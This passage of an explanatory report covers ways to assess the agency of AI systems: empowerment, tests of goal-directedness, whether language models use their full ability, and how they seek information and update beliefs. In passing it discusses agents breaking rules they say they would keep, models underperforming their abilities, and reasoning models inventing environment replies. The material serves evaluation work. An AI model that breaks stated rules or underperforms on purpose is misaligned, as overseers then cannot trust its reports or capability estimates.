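| Normative | Can state which of two conflicting instructions it would follow | Can follow one instruction and disregard the other | Must also handle company rules and refusals of approval |
| Generative | Can propose an unrequested goal | Can build an unrequested tool during a task | Can also put that tool into use, but cannot start work between tasks |

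Causal agency changes most from left to right, because each step gives the agent more to act on. Epistemic agency increases mainly when the scaffold lets the agent look for evidence itself. How the model ranks rules may not change, but the evidence about normative agency improves, because a model that says it would keep a rule might break it when it can act. Generative agency remains limited even in the finished product, which cannot open its own tasks.

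A restriction can hide what a system would otherwise do. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capacity to act from behaviour, giving the example of the best poker player at a table who loses because of bad cards. Similarly, a coding agent that publishes nothing harmful from a sandbox may have no means of publishing. In that case, the assessor should record that the sandbox prevented publication rather than count the result as restraint.

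It is harder to decide whether the system should include an engineer who approves each change. If it does, the combined system can take the website offline, but the normative results partly reflect the engineer's judgment. If it doesn't, the agent can only propose changes, which understates the danger when the engineer approves everything without reading it. For an agency profile, it is usually better to exclude the engineer and record how often they refuse a change and what they see before deciding.

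Results for one system boundary do not transfer to another. Anthropic contrasts METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the length of turns in Claude Code, where the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. In Claude Code, unlike in METR's tests, the agent stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. The difference between the two figures does not measure the effect of those interruptions, though, because only Anthropic's figure measures how long the agent worked.

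### Agency as something people grant

Some social scientists would object to measuring agency at all. In *Agents without Agency*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, Timaite and Castelle reject treating agency as something an AI system has more or less of. They call this "commensuration", a sociological term for turning differences of kind into differences of quantity. They cite the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured" and urged researchers to study how it varies with social setting.

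Their alternative comes from work by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control behaviour, design it to accomplish something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability depends on other people, who may praise or blame the behaviour, ask for reasons, and recognise rights and duties to act. Both can be spread over several people and machines. For example, a person shares control with a self-driving car differently than with an ordinary one, and people dispute who should answer for an accident when the car is self-driving.

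Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research with this account. All six included control and the design of behaviour, but only one, by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. Timaite and Castelle chose the definitions as typical examples, so the comparison illustrates a tendency but doesn't show how common it was.

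In their view, a system becomes an agent when people consistently hold it to account, or when the law does, a process they call social licensing. California, for example, has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. They think it still sounds absurd to ask whether a user would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They suspect that companies benefit from talk of increasing agency because it shifts blame for failures from the software's makers to the software itself.

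Timaite and Castelle are persuasive about accountability, since no test of the coding agent could settle who should answer for an outage. But an assessor can still measure the agent's abilities. Flexibility is a set of capacities, and the assessor can test whether the agent anticipates a reviewer's objections without deciding whether anyone should blame it. If the agent and the reviewer have that capacity only together, the assessor can widen the system's boundary to include both.

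A more serious problem is that the numbers have no common scale across components, so level 3 for causal agency and level 3 for normative agency are not equal amounts of anything. The same problem can also arise within a component. To give causal agency a single level, the assessor has to decide how much reach makes up for a lack of sensitivity to consequences. Reporting reach and sensitivity separately avoids that decision.

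### Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that agency can be measured, but only relative to a frame of reference. It starts from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. It then argues that an observer has to make some prior choice to establish any of these.

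The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the problem of boundaries, because an observer can treat the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the source of an action depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. For example, a model of a coding agent that contains only the user's request and the published change makes the user look like the only source. If the observer adds the agent's choice between several possible fixes, the agent may appear as a source too.

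Goals raise a different difficulty, because an observer can describe any system that produces outputs as pursuing one. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has a mathematical version of this problem. Suppose that the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is always

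$$R(s,a)=0$$

Every way of behaving then earns the same total, zero, so any behaviour is consistent with pursuing this reward. To rule out such empty goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as preferring the simplest explanation or the one that best predicts behaviour.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes the observer counts. Suppose a program has a fixed rule that assigns an action to every input. It adapts in the sense that different inputs produce different actions, but an observer who requires the rule itself to change will say that it does not adapt.

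*Agency in Physics* (2020) makes the related argument that calling something an agent is partly a choice about how to describe events. When a person compresses a gas by pushing a piston, physicists may treat the push as a free choice and ignore its physical causes. Wind could compress the gas in the same way. On this account, an agent is a system described without its physical links to the rest of the world.

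Kagan and colleagues reply that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They instead classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to inputs without memory, while Class II systems have memory but process information by fixed rules. In Class III systems, the system's activity changes the rules themselves. They propose that only Class III systems can have agency, although belonging to that class is not enough.

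This test still requires the assessor to choose the system's boundary. Suppose the coding agent's model never changes, but its scaffold saves notes that alter how it handles later tasks. The assessor could put the agent in Class II by treating the notes as stored information, or in Class III by treating them as part of its rules. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are often unclear, especially when one system operates inside another.

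### What a stated frame can settle

A measure can depend on a frame of reference and still be useful. A passenger sitting on a moving train has a speed of zero relative to the train and perhaps 100 kilometres per hour relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and observers who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. Similarly, assessors who agree to test the installed coding agent with a particular set of permissions can establish whether it can publish a change without approval.

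*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports three suggestions for choosing and stating a frame, made at a 2026 symposium organised by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. The AI researcher Tegan Maharaj asked researchers to state explicitly how they define agency and make it observable. The philosopher Jeff Sebo recommended asking about specific capacities instead of whether a system is "really" an agent. The ethicist Dominic Martin proposed starting from the practical question at stake, such as responsibility or governance.

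Martin's advice helps with the choice of frame, which Abel and colleagues call arbitrary. Several boundaries may be plausible in general, but some are wrong for a given purpose. A company that wants to know whether the coding agent could take its website offline will get the wrong answer if it leaves the publishing tool outside the boundary.

People with different purposes may still choose different frames. A developer could test the model alone and report little causal agency, while a regulator could test the installed product and report a great deal. Physics has a formula for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has one for converting a model's agency profile into a product's. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame and no established way to choose one.

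Stating the frame also leaves open whether the results concern agency at all. At the symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so are not agents in any meaningful sense. Xabier Barandiaran, whose earlier work supplied much of the account that Abel and colleagues start from, described current AI as intelligence without agency, because it does not maintain itself as living things do and nothing matters to it. If they are right, the profile describes behaviour that only resembles agency. That would matter a great deal for moral status but much less for the risk of an outage, because the website would go offline either way.

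### How people judge an autonomous AI system

If people grant agency to AI systems, researchers can study how they do it. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report five experiments on a related judgment, causal responsibility, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. English-speaking participants, recruited online in the UK and the US, read about a fictional AI system that hacked bank accounts after an exchange with a user. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and the user had each caused the losses.

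In the second experiment, each participant read one of three versions, which differed in how much the AI decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people, although the group sizes they report (54, 56 and 52) add up to 162.

| AI agency in the story | What happened | Mean causality rating, AI | Mean causality rating, user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The user told the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 62.2 | 82.0 |
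| Medium | The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| High | The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Participants rated the AI as more of a cause when it chose the means itself. Autonomy wasn't the only difference, however, because the low-agency version also describes the user as malicious and has him request a crime. The small difference in ratings between the medium- and high-agency versions was not statistically significant, even though the AI sets its own goal only in the high-agency version, so an assessor could not use judgments like these to detect generative agency.

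Another experiment, with 160 participants, reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the bank. The person's mean causality rating was about 92, compared with 79.5 for the AI that made the same decision in the earlier experiment.

Carro and Lagnado also changed the boundary of the AI system by dividing it into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. They recruited another 160 people for this version. In the medium-agency story, the planning model was rated 68.7 and the tool 78.4. The user was rated 25.0, down from 50.9 in the undivided version, although the user made the same request in both. In the low-agency story, the division had little effect.

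Members of the public made these judgments about a fictional crime, so the judgments are not evidence of what any real AI system can do. Trained assessors might also be less affected by the description, particularly if they had a rubric stating what a system must do to reach each level. But assessors who read different descriptions of a system may disagree for that reason alone, so they should all receive the same description.

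### The assessment record

Official guidance on AI testing also calls for careful documentation. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on draft practices to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft begins with defining what the evaluation is for. A guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, adds that people testing agents need to consider the design of the scaffold, which can change the scores, and the configuration of the sandbox.

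For an agency profile, the record must state:

- the question that the assessment should answer, and who asked it
- the boundary, including the versions of the model and scaffold, any other agents, and what the assessor left out
- the tools, the permission for each one, and the data and memory available
- whether the system acted in a sandbox or on live systems
- who could approve, monitor or interrupt its actions, what they saw, and how often they stepped in
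- the dates and length of the assessment, and any updates during it
- the definition of each component and the behaviour that counted as evidence for it
- who judged the results, what description of the system they received, and what they could not observe

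## Assessing causal agency: what the system can change

The two parts of causal agency, reach and sensitivity to consequences, need separate tests because a system can have one without the other. A timer that cuts the power to a hospital every midnight has great reach, but it would behave the same way if it controlled a garden lamp. A chess program chooses every move for its effects but can change only the position on the board.

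### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of control that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry about what the system will observe afterwards. If *A* is the action and *S′* the later observation,

$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

The distribution *p(a)* describes how often the system takes each action. The mutual information *I(A;S′)* is how much an observer learns about the later observation from knowing the action. Engineers call its maximum over all choices of *p(a)* the channel capacity, which they also use to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

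Suppose the coding agent can publish any of eight versions of a web page, and each version appears reliably and looks different from the others. Mutual information is highest when the agent chooses all eight equally often, so its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

If the company introduces an approval rule that leaves the agent only two outcomes, publishing one approved version or leaving the page alone, its empowerment falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The rule has this effect only if someone enforces it. If an engineer approves whatever the agent submits, the agent can still bring about all eight outcomes, and its empowerment stays at 3 bits.

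Unreliable tools also reduce empowerment. If the publishing tool has a 10% chance of swapping the two remaining outcomes, the result is

$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The tool works nine times out of ten, but the agent loses almost half its empowerment. If the tool swapped the outcomes half the time, the agent's choice would make no difference and its empowerment would be zero.

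### Empowerment in a maze

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) use empowerment to distinguish what they call zero-, intermediate- and high-agency types. Active inference is a theory from neurobiology in which an agent acts to bring about observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty about the world.

The researchers simulated an agent in a T-shaped maze. From the junction it can go left, right or down to a cue. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock. Each arm is equally likely to have the cheese, and the cue shows which one does. An agent that enters an arm can't leave, and it observes the same thing from then on. The researchers set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the maze, gave it a preference for cheese and an aversion to shocks, and let it plan only one step ahead. They then compared its empowerment at the start with its empowerment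 after each possible first move.

| Agent's situation | Actions with distinguishable results | Empowerment | Type of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the left or right arm | 1 | 0 bits | Zero |
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | About 1.585 bits | High |

At the start, going left and going right count as one action because each offers an even chance of cheese or a shock. Visiting the cue gives the agent one bit of information, after which all three actions have different, predictable results. Exploring therefore increased the agent's control, as the researchers had predicted.

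The three values are weaker evidence about types of agent than their labels suggest, because they all belong to one simulated agent at different points in a small maze and so describe its situation. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that prefers to see the same thing twice would enter an arm first and lose its empowerment. But if that agent had the same beliefs as the simulated one, it would also have 1 bit of empowerment at the start, because this version of the measure ignores preferences.

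Other versions of empowerment give different results. Objective empowerment uses the true effects of each action, while subjective empowerment uses the effects the agent expects. Potential empowerment counts every available action, while actual empowerment counts only those consistent with the agent's preferences. A footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball almost anywhere, but has only one sensible option if they want to score. The cheese-seeking agent has zero actual empowerment throughout because it always visits the cue and then takes the cheese.

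An assessor measuring reach needs the objective, potential version of causal agency. The damage a coding agent could do depends on what its tools actually do, including tools it has had no reason to use so far. Any gap between the objective and subjective versions is also worth recording, because an agent that mistakes a live website for a sandbox could take the site offline by accident.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that as empowerment rises, people must rely less on external controls and more on shaping an agent's preferences. Their maze doesn't establish this, and the coding agent is a counterexample, because an enforced approval rule cuts its empowerment from 3 bits to 1 regardless of its preferences.

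The result also depends on how the observer describes the maze. A standard software version records the agent's position as well as what it finds, which gives 24 possible observations. Going left and going right then lead to different observations from the start, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. The researchers built a simpler maze to avoid this and suggest counting only the observations that matter to the agent.

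### Why bits do not measure harm

Empowerment counts the distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of how much they matter. An agent that can set a button to any of eight colours has 3 bits of empowerment, and an agent that can only keep or delete a hospital's patient records has 1 bit. If the first agent could also delete the records, that ninth outcome would raise its empowerment only to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

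The number of people affected is also missing. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy levels do take the importance of the environment into account.

| Impact | Simulated environment | Environment mediated by people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
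| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Minor, usually local and temporary | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate, with substantial and lasting changes | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive, approaching full control | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Below the first row, each level equals a score of 1 to 3 for impact plus a score of 0 to 2 for the environment. Adding the scores counts one step of impact the same as one step of environment, although both scales are ordinal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need adjusting, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

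The companion chatbot is easy to place in the table because its influence is minor and passes through a person, which gives it E.2. The coding agent is harder to place. Its changes reach customers directly, so its environment is neither simulated nor mediated, but a website isn't a physical space either. If its impact is intermediate, one assessor might call the environment "physical" because the consequences are real, and rate the agent E.4. Another might call it "simulated" because engineers can restore the old version, and rate the agent E.2.

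Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring impact by empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, where intermediate impact starts at 0.33 and comprehensive impact at 0.67. Empowerment in bits has no fixed upper limit, so the assessor must choose a maximum to divide by. The coding agent has 1 bit under the approval rule, so its impact is barely intermediate if the maximum is its original 3 bits, but comprehensive if the maximum is the 1 bit that the rule allows.

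For most practical decisions, a short list of the most serious changes the system could make is more useful than either number. For each change, the assessor can state whom it would affect, whose approval it needs and how quickly someone could reverse it.

### Testing whether effects influence the choice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea behind the example of Mr Jones's sprinkler into a formal test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

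Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

Choosing left gives the mouse a 30% chance of getting the cheese. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should choose left. It should also switch to left if the cheese stays put but the ice now usually sends it in the direction opposite to its choice.

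An assessor can apply the same test to the coding agent in a sandbox:

1. **Choose what to record.** The agent has to publish a bug fix by route A or route B. The assessor records which route it takes, whether the website restarts, and whether customers can complete purchases.
2. **Measure the baseline.** Route A avoids a restart, while route B causes one and blocks purchases. The assessor explains this in the documentation the agent reads, then runs the task many times.
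3. **Reverse the effects.** Route B now avoids the restart. The assessor updates the documentation, changes nothing else and repeats the runs. An agent that chooses by effects should switch to B.
4. **Reverse the effects secretly.** The documentation still describes the old arrangement, and the agent has no way to discover the change before choosing. If it switches anyway, chance or an accidental hint may explain the result in step 3.
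5. **Make the choice irrelevant.** Both routes now lead to the same release process, and the agent knows this. The assessor varies whether that process causes a restart. If the agent's choice of route still varies with it, the agent is responding to something other than the effects of its choice.
6. **Separate ends from means.** A backup server now handles purchases during a restart. The assessor tells the agent and repeats steps 2 and 3. An agent that avoided restarts only to protect purchases should no longer have a reason to switch routes.

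Suppose the agent chooses route A in 46 of 50 baseline runs and in 4 of 50 after the reversal. The switch is strong evidence that it responds to the effects. If it still chose A in 41 runs after the reversal, habit would better explain most of its behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues' test classifies a system as an agent or not. To measure how well a system adapts, MacDermott and colleagues suggest comparing its performance with and without the change. In this example, an agent that switches in 46 of 50 runs protects purchases as often as before, while one that keeps choosing A in 41 of the 50 runs protects them in only nine.

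Step 6 can mislead if the assessor leaves out an important variable. An agent that still avoids restarts might treat avoiding them as an end in itself, or might be protecting something else, such as a colleague's unsaved work. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can label an intermediate outcome as the goal when the real goal is missing from the model.

The result also depends on where the assessor draws the system's boundary. A thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it fails the test. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process adapts to new consequences but the finished policy doesn't. A language model with fixed internal settings can still pass if it changes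 its choices in response to information in its prompt, so the assessor has to update the documentation in step 3.

The test can also reveal influence that designers overlooked. Kenton and colleagues identify such influence in a proposed content recommender that aims for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. The researchers who proposed it argued that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and then the recommender's policy. The recommender's influence on opinions would therefore be goal-directed. An assessor could similarly vary how a simulated user responds to the companion chatbot's messages and check whether the chatbot changes what it sends.

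### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) grades a system's goal-directedness by how well a proposed goal predicts what the system does. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and resembles Dung's test for minimal goal-directedness.

The assessor first writes the proposed goal as a utility function *U*, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every average value a system could achieve, the assessor finds the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The assessor then picks the one that best predicts the system's real policy *π*. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the advantage of this prediction over guessing that every action is equally likely:

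$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \text{information available})-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here *π\** ranges over the most random policies, *D* over the system's decisions, and *n_D* is the number of options in each decision. Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the best prediction of its move has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for an even guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

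A system scores zero if it acts at random or cannot affect the outcome in question. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour can be predicted equally well from the cheese's location. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, reaching about 6.9 for ten two-way choices, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of 40 squares, where a simulated agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four in each direction and gave the agent the best policy for each version. Its score for the stated goal fell as the goal became easier, because reaching an easy goal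 is weak evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When a program instead searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares.

MEG can score a habit as highly as the pursuit of a goal. If route A is always the safe route and the coding agent always takes it, the goal of protecting purchases predicts every choice and the agent gets the maximum score. Reversing the routes' effects, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, would show whether the agent takes route A to protect purchases. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their measure covers only the conditions under which they observe a system, and suggest such changes to separate true goals from accidental ones.

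### Whether language models use their full ability

A system may fail to bring about an outcome because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. A time horizon does not separate these explanations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do so by comparing a model's result with the result it could have achieved:

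$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result at full ability}-\text{random result}}$$

All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, a model's measured abilities should let it average 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. The model improved on chance by 1.5 cm out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

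The researchers estimated full ability by testing each part of a job separately, then simulating how well the model would do on the whole job if it performed every part as well as it had in those tests. The four tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high.

| Task | What the model has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible two-block tower | Each height measurement has a typical error of 10%, so the model needs to repeat it |
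| Cognitive effort | Divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height | The model knows the heights but must compare many arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | A 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one, and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia extract |
| Combined | Measure, plan and build | All of the above |

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of their full ability on some tasks, especially those that involved gathering information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to their full ability, with a remaining gap too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only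 task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without remeasuring.

More capable models did not always make fuller use of their abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly when the researchers measured how readily each one rebuilt a collapsed tower. This measure is close to goal persistence, which belongs under normative agency.

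Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its estimated full ability.

A model with a low score may still be pursuing a goal. If it skips measurements, it could be doing so because its developers trained it to finish quickly or keep its output short. The score also assumes that the model understands how the parts of the job fit together, which the logs largely confirmed. The researchers excluded runs that took too long, mostly by smaller models, which may have raised those models' scores. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results provide little evidence about agents that rely on such models.

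Later work adds evidence from inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) begins with standard capability tests, then changes the environment and introduces tasks with several goals, some implicit. It combines these with probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Probes could reveal a goal that nobody thought to test for. But a model may represent information that it doesn't use, so an assessor would still have to check whether changing that information changes the model's actions.

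### When the possible outcomes cannot be listed

These methods work best when an assessor can list what might happen. No assessor can do that for a coding agent on a live system, where each method fails in a different way.

To calculate empowerment, an assessor needs the probability of every outcome after every action. Even where this is possible, the result might be meaningless. For example, an agent that can write any 100-character file from a set of 100 symbols has about 664 bits of empowerment over that file, even if nobody ever opens it.

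Kenton and colleagues' full procedure requires too many experiments. It represents each variable together with the mechanism that sets it, so ten variables become 20. Even if each had only two settings, checking every pair under every combination of the other 18 could take about 100 million comparisons. Kenton and colleagues note that faster procedures exist, but these usually need stronger assumptions. An assessor can instead test a few chosen effects, as in the example with the two release routes. The results may not hold for other effects, since an agent that adapts to the risk of an outage may still ignore the risk of leaking data.

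MEG becomes impractical to calculate as the number of possible states grows. Besides records of past behaviour, the assessor needs to run other policies in the same environment, which a company would probably not allow on its live website. When the goal is unknown, the search may miss the one that best explains the system's behaviour, making the score too low. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the outcome is the system's own output, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, so applying the measure to a language model's text would reveal very little.

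With Everitt and colleagues' score, an assessor doesn't have to list every outcome, but the job must divide into parts that can be tested separately and produce a result the assessor can grade. Few real software projects meet both conditions. Ideally, Everitt and colleagues would use hundreds of tasks across dozens of fields before treating goal-directedness as an established property of a model.

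The efficacy levels still work for large systems because they rely on an assessor's judgment instead of a complete list. An assessor can make that judgment easier to check by grouping outcomes before testing, for example into "website working", "website slow", "website offline" and "customer data lost". With four groups, empowerment can be at most 2 bits. The choice of groups also determines which differences count, so a second assessor needs to use the same groups.

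In the resulting entry for the coding agent, an assessor might write that the agent can take the website offline without approval, that engineers need ten minutes to restore the site, and that the agent switched to the safer route in 46 of 50 sandbox runs. If nobody tested how the agent responds to the risk of losing customer data, the assessor should note that too.

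## Assessing epistemic agency: how the system forms and revises beliefs

An assessor can observe a system's epistemic agency through four abilities: seeking missing information, updating on evidence, calibrating its confidence, and keeping a well-supported belief under social pressure.

Knowing many facts is not part of epistemic agency, but it can distort the tests, because a system that already knows an answer does not need to look for it. Assessors can reduce this problem by basing tests on invented facts, or by testing resistance to pressure only on questions the system has shown it can answer.

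### Seeking missing information

A useful question removes uncertainty. If *N* possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ *N* bits. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) defines a question's information gain as the drop in uncertainty after the answer rules out some possibilities. Expected information gain is the average drop over the possible answers, so an assessor can calculate it before receiving an answer.

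Suppose the coding agent is investigating an outage with four equally likely causes: a full disk, a database fault, an expired certificate and a bad update. Its uncertainty is 2 bits. A check that shows whether the cause is among the first two or the last two always leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit of uncertainty, for a gain of 1 bit. Checking only the disk has a one in four chance of identifying the cause but otherwise leaves three possibilities, so the expected gain is about 0.81 bits.

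Answers can also be wrong. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, allow for this in their formula for yes-or-no questions:

$$\mathrm{EIG}=H_b\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-H_b(\varepsilon)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the true answer is yes, *ε* is the chance that the reply is wrong, and *H_b(x)* is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event with probability *x* happens. If yes and no are equally likely, a 10% chance of error cuts the information gained from the question from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, as with the unreliable publishing tool.

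Grand and colleagues tested this ability with a version of the game Battleship. A "Captain" has to sink hidden ships on an 8-by-8 board with at most 40 shots, and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a "Spotter" who sees the whole board. They recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had three language models play as Captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. They scored each Captain's shooting from 0 to 1, combining the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

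GPT-5 scored 0.716, GPT-4o 0.450 and Llama-4-Scout 0.367. The two weaker models used nearly all their questions, often early in the game. Of these questions, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's and 14.6% of GPT-4o's had no expected information gain. GPT-5 and the human players asked only about eight questions per game, and few were redundant.

A program then chose the most informative of up to ten questions that the model proposed. This nearly eliminated the weaker models' redundant questions but raised their shooting scores by less than 0.03. When programs also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama's score rose to 0.764 and GPT-4o's to 0.782. An assessor should therefore record how well a system finds information separately from how well it uses it. The improvement came from the scaffold, so it should be credited to the assisted system and not to the language model alone.

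Battleship tests how well a system asks questions when the rules prompt it to. Epistemic agency also requires the system to notice without a reminder that it lacks information. In Everitt and colleagues' block-building task, models measured less carefully when measuring was only part of the job, which suggests that the two abilities can differ.

Outside games, the assessor usually can't calculate expected information gain because nobody can list every possible state of affairs with its probability, as *Grounded in Reality* (2025) points out. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) uses a simpler test of whether a question draws out information that the researchers withheld.

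To use this measure with the coding agent, an assessor could remove one essential detail from a bug report, such as the browser where the fault occurs. The agent can ask for the detail, but its instructions don't mention asking. The assessor also runs the task with the full report. An agent that asks in 40 of 50 runs with the incomplete report and 3 of 50 with the full one is responding to the missing detail, whereas one that asks in 40 of 50 runs with each report may have a habit of asking.

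### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule specifies how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose the coding agent starts with a 20% probability that a recent update caused an outage. It then finds an error message that appears in 80% of outages caused by updates and in 20% of other outages. The new probability should be

$$\frac{0.8\times0.2}{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8}=0.5$$

An assessor can give the agent these figures, ask for its probability before and after it sees the message, and compare the change with the 30 percentage points that the rule requires. An agent that moves only to 30% has made a third of the required change. The test should also include a message that is equally common in both kinds of outage, which should leave the probability unchanged, and one that is evidence against the update as the cause.

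The right change also depends on how much evidence the system already had. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates the content of a belief from the weight of evidence behind it, using coin flips. If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next flip, after *k* heads in *n* flips, is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

An evaluator can test how a system revises its beliefs by asking it to estimate the chance that an invented coin lands heads. If the system starts with a uniform prior, its estimate should be 67% after 7 heads in 10 flips and 70% after 70 heads in 100. Ten tails in a row should then reduce the first estimate to 36% but the second only to 63%. A system that lowers both estimates by the same amount is ignoring how much evidence it already had. Because the coin is invented, the system cannot have memorised the answer.

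These comparisons assume that the stated probabilities are consistent with each other, which *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats as a precondition for comparing a model with Bayes' rule. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests this by asking a system for the probability of a claim and of its opposite, given the same evidence, and checking whether the two add up to 100%. If the coding agent gives a 60% probability that the update caused the outage and 55% that it didn't, its answer depends partly on the wording.

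*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures such contradictions by how much money a bettor could earn from them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated odds. Researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B a set of 14 related questions for each of 100 stock-days, meaning one stock on one day. Betting against its answers would have earned an average of about 0.2% of the money staked, and at least 1% on six of the stock-days. Most of the contradictions were small, but they were too large to come from rounding.

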